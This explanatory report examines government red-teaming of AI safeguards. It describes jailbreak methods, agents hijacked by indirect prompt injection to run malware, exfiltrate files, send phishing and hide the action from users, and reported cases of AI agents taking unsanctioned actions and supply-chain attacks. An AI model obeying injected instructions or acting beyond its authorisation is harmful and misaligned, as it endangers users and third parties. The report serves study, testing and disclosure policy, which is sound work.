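| The safety monitor's written reasoning | OpenAI | They can see why it blocked a request |
| Internal policies and details of the safeguards' design | OpenAI and Anthropic | They know what the company forbids and where to look |
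| Account bans switched off | OpenAI | They don't lose time opening new accounts |

When an attack on a public chatbot fails, the attacker usually can't tell why. The model may have refused, one classifier may have blocked the question, or another may have blocked the answer, and each calls for a different next attempt. Testers can work out which defence stopped them if the defences are separated. Anthropic's testers could start on a model with no protection and refine their attacks as the company added defences.

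Scores let testers distinguish attacks that nearly worked from hopeless ones, so they know which failures to build on. Automated searches benefit even more because they can try a great many variations.

Testing with defences switched off can be dangerous. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine hacking test. OpenAI explained that the institute had deliberately turned on internet access so that the agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would, and that OpenAI's classifiers for hacking requests were off so that the test would measure the underlying ability. The institute later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which targets software that other people rely on, and has since changed the security of its testing environment. The test measured capabilities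 rather than safeguards, but it depended on the same kind of access.

### Would a real attacker get that far?

Criminals cannot read a safety monitor's reasoning or ask OpenAI to suspend its bans. Testers with such help may find jailbreaks that nobody else outside the company would, and a company that spends its time fixing them might neglect more likely attacks.

OpenAI accepts part of this objection. It wrote that some of the failures the UK institute found would be much harder for malicious users to discover without the same access and expertise. But it argues that the access made the testing more efficient. A small team has weeks to look for weaknesses that the public will have months or years to find, and the extra information makes up some of the difference.

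OpenAI reported that, in the UK institute's view, the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end of the testing. Finding a universal jailbreak that beat all of them now required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. An ordinary user who triggered that many would probably be banned before finishing the jailbreak. Switching off the bans therefore had a second use, because the testers could finish an attack and then see how conspicuous they had been.

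Banning accounts that raise flags is a good defense against an attacker who uses the live product from one account. It is weaker against someone who spreads the attempts over many accounts, and weaker still against someone who gets a finished jailbreak from another person, because most of the flags come from developing the attack. OpenAI did not publish the number of flags or how many it takes to trigger a ban, so outsiders can't check the safety margin.

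There is also a case for testing safeguards against attackers who know more than today's do, because details of a defence leak and outsiders learn how it behaves by experimenting with it. If safeguards hold only because outsiders don't know how they work, they will weaken over time even if the company changes nothing.

The objection is a reasonable criticism of the institute's main measure, the number of hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak. An expert who can see classifier scores will probably need fewer hours than an equally skilled outsider, and nobody has published an estimate of how many fewer. This also affects comparisons between companies. If one developer shares its scores and another does not, the first could look easier to jailbreak because it helped the testers more.

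### How much do these accounts prove?

Nearly all the public evidence about the 2025 work comes from the companies and institutes that took part. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is only a few paragraphs long, credits the companies with providing the necessary access, and refers readers to their posts for details. In *Our 2025 year in review*, the institute's director, Beaumont (2025), wrote that its biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities", but did not say how many were serious or how many the companies had fixed.

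The companies and the institutes both had reasons to describe the testing as a success, since the companies could present themselves as responsible and the institutes depend on being invited back. But some of the details are awkward for their publishers. Anthropic did not have to reveal that a government tester's jailbreak had made it rebuild its safeguards, and a company would be unlikely to go to that expense over a weakness that wasn't real. The accounts are therefore good evidence that the testers found real faults.

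They are much weaker evidence that the public is safer as a result, because there is no comparison group. Nobody knows how GPT-5's safeguards would have performed if the UK institute had not tested them. OpenAI was also running three other testing campaigns on its biological safeguards, totaling more than 5,000 hours, and Anthropic was paying members of the public to report weaknesses. These efforts would probably have found some of the same problems without the institutes.

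The companies could narrow this uncertainty without running an experiment. They have the reports from all their testers, so they could publish how often the institutes found something no other team had. A smaller overlap with other teams' findings would mean that the institutes had added more, and would also suggest that more weaknesses remained to be found.

Counting weaknesses is a poor measure, since one report might describe a jailbreak that gets past every safeguard and another a trivial slip. In 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that there was no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity, which made it harder for developers and governments to discuss the risks consistently. It published a proposed framework and, according to Quartz (2026), was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on an industry-wide version. The criteria are how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad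 that gain is, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could discover it. Such scores would make it possible to compare the institutes' findings with those of a company's own red team.

Md Raz of New York University, the only independent researcher CyberScoop quoted, said that in his experience commercial models were getting harder to jailbreak with each release. That fits the UK institute's measurements from the same year, but it does not show that government testing caused the improvement.

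### Government testing of safeguards in 2026

The UK institute has since extended its agreements to more companies. Its partnership with Google DeepMind, announced on 11 December 2025, provides for shared data, joint publications and research on alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people intend. Beaumont does not mention attacks on safeguards when describing it. The Microsoft partnership, announced on 5 May 2026, does include safeguard testing, evaluations of dangerous capabilities and research on how society can withstand harm from AI.

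The most useful public sources on individual models are system cards, in which developers describe a model's abilities, risks and tests when they release it. A card may report government tests of the model's abilities but none of its safeguards.

In the card for GPT-5.5, from spring 2026, OpenAI reports both kinds of test by the UK institute. To measure the model's hacking ability, the institute used a version with reduced refusals, which succeeded on 90.5% of the institute's expert-level tasks when it had five tries at each. The safeguards test produced the universal six-hour jailbreak already described, which drew forbidden help on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had provided, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent.

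OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. But the version it gave the institute had a configuration fault, so months of attacks and repairs in 2025 ended before the institute could verify that the final defences worked. OpenAI reported that its final configuration blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from separate campaigns by outside testers, but that result doesn't cover the jailbreak the institute had found.

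**Claude Fable 5.** Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in June, covers this model and Claude Mythos 5. The UK institute tested the safeguards in Fable 5's final launch version and, as SC Media reported, took a few hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days it had extended the jailbreak to harmful multi-step tasks, but it did not get the model to complete a long task. As with GPT-5.6 Sol, the institute's experts succeeded where FAR.AI's ready-made attacks had failed.

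The few hours for Fable 5 and the six for GPT-5.5 do not measure the same thing. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked in long agent tasks as well as on single questions, and the first one for Fable 5 did not. The testers also warned that their results were interim, that they had worked in a compressed period, and that they had needed to adapt their methods to long agent tasks. The time they took was therefore, in their words, "not a measure of the relative robustness" of the model's safeguards.

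**GPT-6 Astra.** OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 as the first model to reach the highest level of hacking capability on the company's risk scale. OpenAI had earlier promised to work with governments and safety institutes on deploying such models responsibly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, describes red-teaming by staff and outsiders but names no government tester. The part of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on jailbreak red-teaming doesn't name one either. It names SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and mentions four private red-teaming organisations without identifying them.

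SecureBio found that the safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. The four private organisations received feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, similar to the help the institutes had in 2025. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which covered both how much forbidden help an attack unlocked and how much it weakened the model's abilities. OpenAI's automated searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with hacking, and the company added defences against them.

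A government may have tested Astra's safeguards even though the card reports no such test. A company may leave a test out of its card, as OpenAI did with the o1 results, or may withhold a model from British testers. The UK institute published an evaluation of Astra on 28 September, which found that in simulations the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. This finding concerns Astra's own conduct and does not indicate how many hours an expert would need to jailbreak it.

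## What has the American centre's red-teaming found?

The American centre has shown through red-teaming that attackers can turn AI agents against their users, and that an agent's score against known attacks poorly predicts how well it will resist new ones. The centre has published much less about jailbreaks. Most of its jailbreak results come from assessments of Chinese models, and critics regard those assessments as trade policy.

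### Why the centre concentrated on agents

An AI agent with access to email, files and a web browser can do harm that a text-only chatbot can't, such as sending the user's files to a stranger. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which CAISI published in January 2025 under its original name, traces agents' vulnerability to hijacking to an old problem in computer security. Most agents combine the developer's instructions with whatever they are reading in a single input to the model. An email from a stranger therefore reaches the model in much the same form as an order from the user, and the model has to work out which to obey.

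Hijacking is therefore a flaw in a product, closer to a security hole in a web browser than to misuse. Working on it suits an agency whose job is to help industry, because everybody except the attacker wants the defence to work, whereas a biologist may resent a chatbot that refuses to discuss viruses. CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) is open about the commercial motive. It warns that insecure agents could endanger public safety and critical infrastructure, and that they could also hold back adoption that would otherwise help American competitiveness.

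### New attacks on a resistant model

For its 2025 experiment the centre used AgentDojo, a public test environment built by researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging app Slack and a bank. In each test, a user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the agent comes across data containing an attacker's instructions. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

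The agents ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, one of the most resistant models in AgentDojo's own results. Staff spent several days fixing bugs in the environment and adding more dangerous tasks for the attacker to attempt:

- downloading and running a program from an untrusted address, which could give the attacker control of the user's computer;
- sending large amounts of the user's data, such as all their cloud files, to an unknown recipient;
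- sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet.

The agent frequently complied with all of these.

The staff then worked with red-teamers from the UK institute to design attacks for this particular model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the office tasks and scored them on other office tasks, so an attack could not do well just by fitting the examples its designers had seen. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that a real attacker would not need to know much about the target system.

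Both figures are accurate, but they measure different things. The 11% shows how well Anthropic had prepared its model for attacks that were already public, which it resisted much better than its predecessor did. A buyer who saw only that figure might have thought the problem was nearly solved.

Models' responses vary between runs, so an attack that fails once may work on another try. On a set of five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attack had at least a one-in-ten chance on each independent try, the average after 25 would be at least 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. Some attacks must therefore have had almost no chance of working on each try.

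An average also doesn't show how much damage a successful attack would do. The five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Running a malicious program worried the centre most, because the agent did it often and it would make many other attacks possible. Stealing data worked less often, but CAISI argued that developers should still take it seriously because the consequences would be much worse.

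The experiment tested one model with simulated tools, without the extra monitoring and permission checks that a company might build into a finished product. Six months later the centre tried an attack on a finished product.

### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 the centre red-teamed ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI had given the team early access, which helped them understand how the system was built, and they then tested the released version. They found two previously unknown security flaws that, under certain circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

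The testers used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. At first they thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because the product's other protections would stop an attack, but they later found they could bypass those protections by also hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. The centre reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

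A conventional security team might have filed these flaws as unexploitable, and a team that tested only the model would not have found them. This is the best public evidence for the centre's practice of putting cybersecurity and machine-learning specialists on one team. OpenAI repaired the flaws quickly but did not explain what it changed. Companies often patch ordinary software flaws in a day, but nobody has a comparable patch for hijacking. The repair probably broke this particular chain of attacks and left the underlying weakness in place, even though OpenAI was also applying lessons from its work with the UK institute to its agents.

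### A competition with 464 attackers

A public competition in late 2025 showed how widespread that weakness was. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes three weeks of attacks on 13 models through a website run by Gray Swan AI, with $40,000 in prizes. The UK institute sponsored the event with several AI companies and helped design the scenarios. The American centre helped work out how to analyse the results and receives the data, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Staff from both institutes, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper.

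An attacker usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent messages, and the hijacked agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary, which looks normal to the user. Concealment matters because few people check the long log of steps an agent took to reach its answer.

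The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. They hijacked every model at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants hijacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. Agents that call software tools were easier to hijack (4.8%) than agents that operate a computer through its screen (3.1%) or write code (2.5%).

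The 0.5% success rate includes every failed draft, so it measures how rarely people found a working attack. When the researchers reran attacks that had already worked on the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A criminal who has found a working attack can therefore expect it to succeed far more often than 0.5% of the time.

In other ways the competition made attacks easier than in real life. Participants could see the conversation up to the point of the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas a real attacker would have to find out or guess. Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single chance to influence the agent. They did not study attackers who adapt to its replies. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may have made them easier to attack. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 resisted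 attacks somewhat better with reasoning on, but the team could not test this across all the models.

The researchers also tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model from the Chinese company Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who can break the best-defended model can therefore break most of the others with little extra effort. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign that the models share a weakness in how they learn to follow instructions.

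More capable models were not reliably safer, as the UK institute's Trends Report had already noted. The correlation between GPQA scores and attack success was r = −0.31. Its square almost exactly matches the R² in that report, so the two figures may well come from the same competition.

Developers have since replaced most of these models. The competition is now held repeatedly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American developer Reflection, lists rounds in April, June, July and August 2026 and includes the American centre, under its newest name, among the partners.

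### Chinese models: measurement or trade policy?

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the centre to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. The centre released at least five assessments over the following year, the last with the UK institute. Only two included tests of jailbreaks or hijacking.

| Model and date of assessment | Jailbreaks and refusals | Hijacking | Capability |
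|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for US models | R1-0528 was 12 times likelier to obey an attacker than leading US models | Behind the best US models, by most in hacking and software |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | No result reported | No result reported | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind US leaders |
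| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | No result reported | No result reported | About eight months behind US leaders |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Refused most malicious hacking questions, even under public jailbreaks, but answered more sensitive biology questions than US models | Never hijacked by public attacks | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026, with the UK institute) | No jailbreak test; its safeguards did not stop it attempting offensive hacking tasks | No result reported | Well behind the best US models at hacking, but ahead of GLM-5.2 |

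The DeepSeek assessment received the most attention. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, in a simulated environment, hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

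Eric Hartford, who makes open models without refusals, saw protectionism in the centre's assessment of DeepSeek. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than heavily trained American ones, and attributes this to a smaller budget for safety training. He objects to the framing, arguing that the centre relied partly on private benchmarks that outsiders cannot check, did not test American models for American bias, and left out open models such as Llama and Mistral. Hartford overstates the last point, since the American models assessed included gpt-oss, which OpenAI had released with open weights.

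A more serious problem is that all four of the centre's American comparison models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the Gray Swan competition a few months later, those two companies' models were among the hardest to hijack, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than every other model, including the Chinese ones. The recycled attacks succeeded 51% of the time against Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and 53% of the time against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. If the centre had compared DeepSeek with Google's or Amazon's models, the twelvefold gap would probably have been much smaller. The competition suggests that a model's resistance depends on how its developer trained it, and the developer's nationality is at best a rough proxy for that.

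The test conditions also differed. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the centre ran the American models with all the safeguards of the public service, including any separate classifiers, but downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers with nothing added. This comparison is realistic for a company choosing between an American service and a model it would host itself, but less useful for judging how well each developer trained its model. The centre did not test Z.ai's own service, where the results might have differed.

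For open-weight models, the hijacking results are more useful than the jailbreak results. As the centre acknowledges, GLM-5.2's resistance to jailbreaks hardly limits someone who can download it and remove the refusals. But a company that uses the model to handle its email has no reason to remove its defences against hijacking. The centre used the most effective of 31 public attacks for each malicious task, and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system designed new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This automated test covered only one malicious task, and the centre cautiously describes GLM-5.2 as "potentially more robust".

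That result counts against the view that the assessments exist to make Chinese models look bad. So does CAISI's (2026) finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The centre also chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and its estimate that V4 Pro was eight months behind corrected DeepSeek's own figures, which had implied about two. CAISI had earlier judged Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 in most respects, but credited it with advancing the open-weight frontier.

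British involvement gives some independent support for the hacking results. UK AISI and CAISI had Kimi K3 attack the simulated 32-step company network for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It got to step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack once in ten attempts. UK AISI also ran its own tests on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. These tests don't check the hijacking figures for DeepSeek, where the choice of comparison models matters most.

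Some supporters of the assessments value them partly as trade policy. In June 2026, after reports that the government had told the centre to stop publishing its findings, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) sent the White House a letter defending the centre's work. Ted Budd, a Republican, praised the centre for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called on the Commerce Department to assess every major Chinese model for jailbreaks, hijacking and other risks within 72 hours of its release. The Chinese site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), reposted a translation of the think tank's report from the WeChat account Wenhua Zongheng. In an introduction, the account's editors argued that such "security threats" are ultimately a way to lobby the American state to suppress China.

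The centre's measurements look honest, and it published results that favoured Chinese models. But policy determined which countries' models it singled out for public assessment, and politicians presented the results as a national contest. A buyer can use the figures for a particular model, but they don't show that an American model is safe from hijacking.

### From attacks to standards

If every model can be hijacked, companies need ways to limit the damage. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that developers should restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted text from steering them, instead of relying on better-trained models alone. The centre began collecting views on such measures with its request for information, published on 8 January 2026 with a deadline of 9 March. It asked companies and researchers:

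- which security threats are peculiar to agents;
- which defences work, from better-trained models to human approval of important actions;
- how to test a particular agent;
- how to restrict and monitor the places where agents operate.

The centre's request covered risks from poisoned or malicious data, backdoors planted in models, and models that cause harm without any attacker because they pursue the wrong goal. It left out the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. The centre was asking how to protect people who use agents, and it treated preventing misuse as a separate question.

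On 17 February, before the deadline, the centre launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three lines of work: supporting industry-developed standards and American leadership in the international bodies that adopt them, supporting open-source protocols for communication between agents, and researching agents' security and identity. The third is the most relevant to the red-teaming, because a hijacked agent can do less harm if, for example, a bank can verify which agent is contacting it and what its user has authorised.

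Any guidelines will be voluntary, like NIST's others, so they will work only if customers ask for them. The centre seems to be counting on that, since NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists "consumer comparison" among the purposes of its security tests. These comparisons would be more useful to buyers if they included all the leading developers. The Gray Swan competition came closer to doing so than the DeepSeek assessment did.

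### DualChem

The centre returned to the subject of misuse through its partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI. They signed a research agreement in February 2025, and on 28 October 2026 Scale published the partnership's first product, a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject.

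Most tests of safeguards use openly harmful requests. DualChem instead has 600 realistic questions that could serve a good or a bad purpose, such as how to carry out a synthesis. Experts wrote the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 leading models on them. The models typically got about half of the questions right, and the best got about 67%. The models often disagreed with experts about how serious a question's dual-use risk was, and they usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dual-use.

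Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and offered little benefit, but they found no such pattern. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, described the gap between recognising a risk and acting on it as the most surprising result. This weakness differs from a jailbreak because the user does not have to bypass any safeguards. Training a model to refuse every dual-use question would remove the gap, but would make the model useless to many working chemists.

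Scale has kept the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the test. The company sells AI testing to governments, and Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop that it could repeat the exercise in any field officials cared about. The published figures cover how accurately and how readily the models answer, but not whether a novice could act on the answers, which the government would need to know before deciding how much of a threat these models pose.

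## How do the institutes publish attack research without helping attackers?

The institutes usually warn the affected company before they publish, then report what the attack achieved and leave out the details needed to repeat it. This makes the attack harder for criminals to copy, but it also makes the findings harder for researchers to check.

If a researcher publishes a new universal jailbreak in full, other researchers can confirm that it works and every developer can test its own models against it, but anyone who wants help with a weapon can use it too. If the researcher says nothing, the weakness stays open for the next person who finds it, and developers go on trusting safeguards that don't work. If the researcher tells only the affected company, the company can fix the fault, but nobody outside learns how serious it was or whether the fix held.

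### Unnamed models and secret questions

The UK institute did not name the models in its May 2024 tests or in the Trends Report's comparison of attack times. Some of its other publications do, including those on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-6 Astra.

Leaving out a model's name does little to hinder attackers, who can try the same attack on every leading chatbot in an afternoon. The best safety argument for anonymity is that a ranking by name would direct attackers to the weakest model. FAR.AI accepted that risk in July 2026 when it published the cost of breaking four named models. Anonymity also spares companies an embarrassing comparison with their rivals, which matters to an institute that needs their consent to run tests. It probably protects the institute's access more than it protects the public.

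The case for keeping test questions secret is stronger. Publishing a full set would show a weapon-maker which steps experts consider difficult. Developers could also train their models on it, which is why Scale kept DualChem private. To illustrate a jailbreak in February 2026, the institute used a request from a public dataset and explained that its own questions were typically much longer and more detailed.

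### The automated jailbreak of February 2026

On 17 February 2026, the institute published its most sensitive paper so far, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026). The paper reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against the safeguards Anthropic and OpenAI used to prevent biological misuse of two leading models.

The team told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication. Both reproduced it with the institute and started work on countermeasures. The institute had tested their products as they stood in November 2025, so the warning can't have come much more than three months before publication.

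AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* leaves out significant details of the technique, the code, and the text that worked against the companies' products. To check whether these omissions made a difference, the team watched experienced research engineers try to build the attack from the public paper, and concluded that the engineers would need to do substantial further research. According to the paper, a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack even with the institute's help. That would stop most amateurs, but a state or a well-funded criminal group could assign a skilled person to the work for several weeks.

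Davies and colleagues gave three reasons for publishing their attack. They wrote that it is "not a one-off vulnerability that can be patched", so everyone who relies on similar defences should know about it. They thought sophisticated attackers were probably already exploring similar ideas. Their results also pointed to a better defence, which is to look for suspicious patterns across many requests as well as judging each one separately.

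The last reason is the most persuasive, because only two companies had received a warning and other developers need the same advice. The claim about sophisticated attackers is plausible, but the team offered no evidence for it, and people could use it to justify publishing almost any attack. The difficulty of patching supports publication, but it also makes the notice period less useful. A company has usually fixed a software flaw by the time the notice period ends. Here the underlying weakness remained, so the public's protection depended on the companies' countermeasures and on the details the institute withheld.

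Withholding details may protect less as AI agents get better at programming. In October 2026, AISI tested this in a different field by asking coding agents to rebuild three published biological AI tools from limited descriptions. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that some developers release only partial information about such tools, partly to prevent misuse. The agents came close to the released version of one tool and matched or exceeded the published results for another, but none clearly succeeded with the third. Giving them the full paper instead of only its abstract helped modestly with one tool and made no consistent difference with the others. *ReproBAIT* (2026), the technical paper on the experiment, concludes that withholding code "does not by itself assure control" over what a tool can do.

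That evidence applies to jailbreaks only by analogy. The experimenters gave the agents training resources, and the agents may have already learned some of the tools in training. Someone rebuilding a jailbreak would also need to test it on a live product without losing their account. Still, the institute's engineers tested the February paper against human readers, and a similar check today would need to include agents.

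### Borrowing from software security

Software companies and security researchers have long dealt with a similar conflict. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately and gives the company a limited period, typically a few months, to fix it before publishing. Some companies also run bug bounties, which pay people for the flaws they report.

In September 2025 the UK institute and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises organisations on computer security, proposed adapting this system to jailbreaks, which they called safeguard bypasses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they advised developers to define what counts as a successful attack, look for weaknesses themselves before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. Sorting through reports takes a lot of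 work, and the two bodies warned that such a programme does not in itself make a model safer. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* explains that developers therefore need mature security procedures first, or they may mishandle the reports.

The reporting channel for ordinary software flaws carries over easily to AI. NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, the software guide that the proposal started from, recommends a dedicated email address or web form so that a report reaches someone who can act on it. But *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% offered no way to report a flaw and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

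Progress since then has been slow. In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper, of the research programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, wrote in AI Frontiers that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper had emailed xAI, now part of SpaceX, about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it elicited instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

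Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object to the secrecy agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their bounties on jailbreaks related to biological and chemical weapons. Researchers who sign may be unable to publish details of a weakness even after the company fixes it, and it is unclear whether they may warn another developer whose model shares it. Anthropic's newer channel for reporting jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking requires no such agreement and allows publication once the researcher and the company agree on timing.

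Jailbreaks can be harder to repair than software flaws. A programmer can often find and correct the faulty lines of code behind a software flaw, but a jailbreak exploits the way a model or classifier has learned to respond, so there may be no such lines to correct. However, when the developer of a closed model makes a repair, it reaches every user immediately, whereas ordinary software stays vulnerable until its owners update it.

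Google has defended leaving jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme by arguing that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both are probably right about some cases. The institutes' 2025 tests led OpenAI to correct settings and Anthropic to restructure safeguards. Correcting a setting takes less time than rebuilding a defence, so a single deadline would not suit every jailbreak.

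A jailbreak can also work on several companies' models, so a researcher who publishes after one company fixes it may expose the others. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the vulnerability-disclosure project disclose.io, describes universal jailbreaks as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". Severity is also hard to judge, because the same jailbreak might be trivial in a shop's chatbot and serious in an agent with access to laboratory equipment. The NCSC and the institute left both problems open.

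Software security addresses the coordination problem through CERT/CC, an American centre that since 1988 has received reports of flaws, passed them to all the affected companies and managed the delay before publication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearing house for jailbreaks, which would also grade their severity and notify governments. In July 2026 researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process, but it will work only if developers choose to respond.

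### Research with attacks that nobody publishes

A withheld jailbreak can still be useful to science if the company that receives it uses it in research. In May 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic published *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, which used 28 jailbreaks to study whether a jailbreak makes a model less competent. The jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bug bounty, academic papers, and red-teamers at the British and American institutes.

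A jailbreak can make a model less competent, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax. Earlier studies of it relied mainly on academic attacks, but most of the 28 jailbreaks Zhu and colleagues used came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked real safeguards. They tested five Claude models on science questions with and without a jailbreak. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost about a third of its accuracy on average. The strongest, Opus 4.6, lost less than 8% when it had the most time to reason.

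Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases for leading models not assume a jailbroken model will be too confused to help a criminal. The evidence is strongest for short multiple-choice questions. In a preliminary trial, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced Opus 4.6's performance on a longer agentic task by 40%, so complicated attacks may still make a model worse at extended work.

The study also provides a published check on the February attack, which Zhu and colleagues reran and found effective. Davies and colleagues had thanked a Zihan Wang for replicating their work, and a researcher of that name at Anthropic co-wrote the study.

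But access to this material is very uneven. Anthropic could study the institutes' attacks because the institutes had used them against Anthropic. A university researcher who wanted to repeat the experiment would have only the academic attacks and other public material.

### Defensive work in the open

The institute publishes more freely when its research concerns how developers train models. In October 2025 it released a study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text where developers are likely to collect training data, hoping that a model will learn a hidden behaviour from it. The AI Security Institute said the finding suggests that such attacks "may be easier than previously believed". Warning one or two companies in advance would not have been enough, because the finding matters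 to everyone who trains a model on text from the internet.

Research on filtering training data is more directly defensive. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, August 2025) tested whether a language model could be prevented from learning dangerous biology in the first place. The team, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK institute and Oxford, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary text and some on text from which a filter had removed documents about sensitive biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the models trained on filtered text did as well as the others on unrelated subjects.

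The team then tried to teach the filtered models the information they had missed. Earlier safeguards for open-weight models had usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training, but these models resisted for up to 10,000. Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in a conversation, for example through a search tool. None of the defences the team tried withstood an attacker who both supplied such information and trained the model further.

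O'Brien and colleagues published their code, data and models, whereas the institute withheld such material for the jailbreak six months later. The difference is reasonable because the models were mediocre by design, and the team measured their knowledge with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous ones. The release was very useful to researchers who wanted to test the defence, with little in it that would help a weapon-maker.

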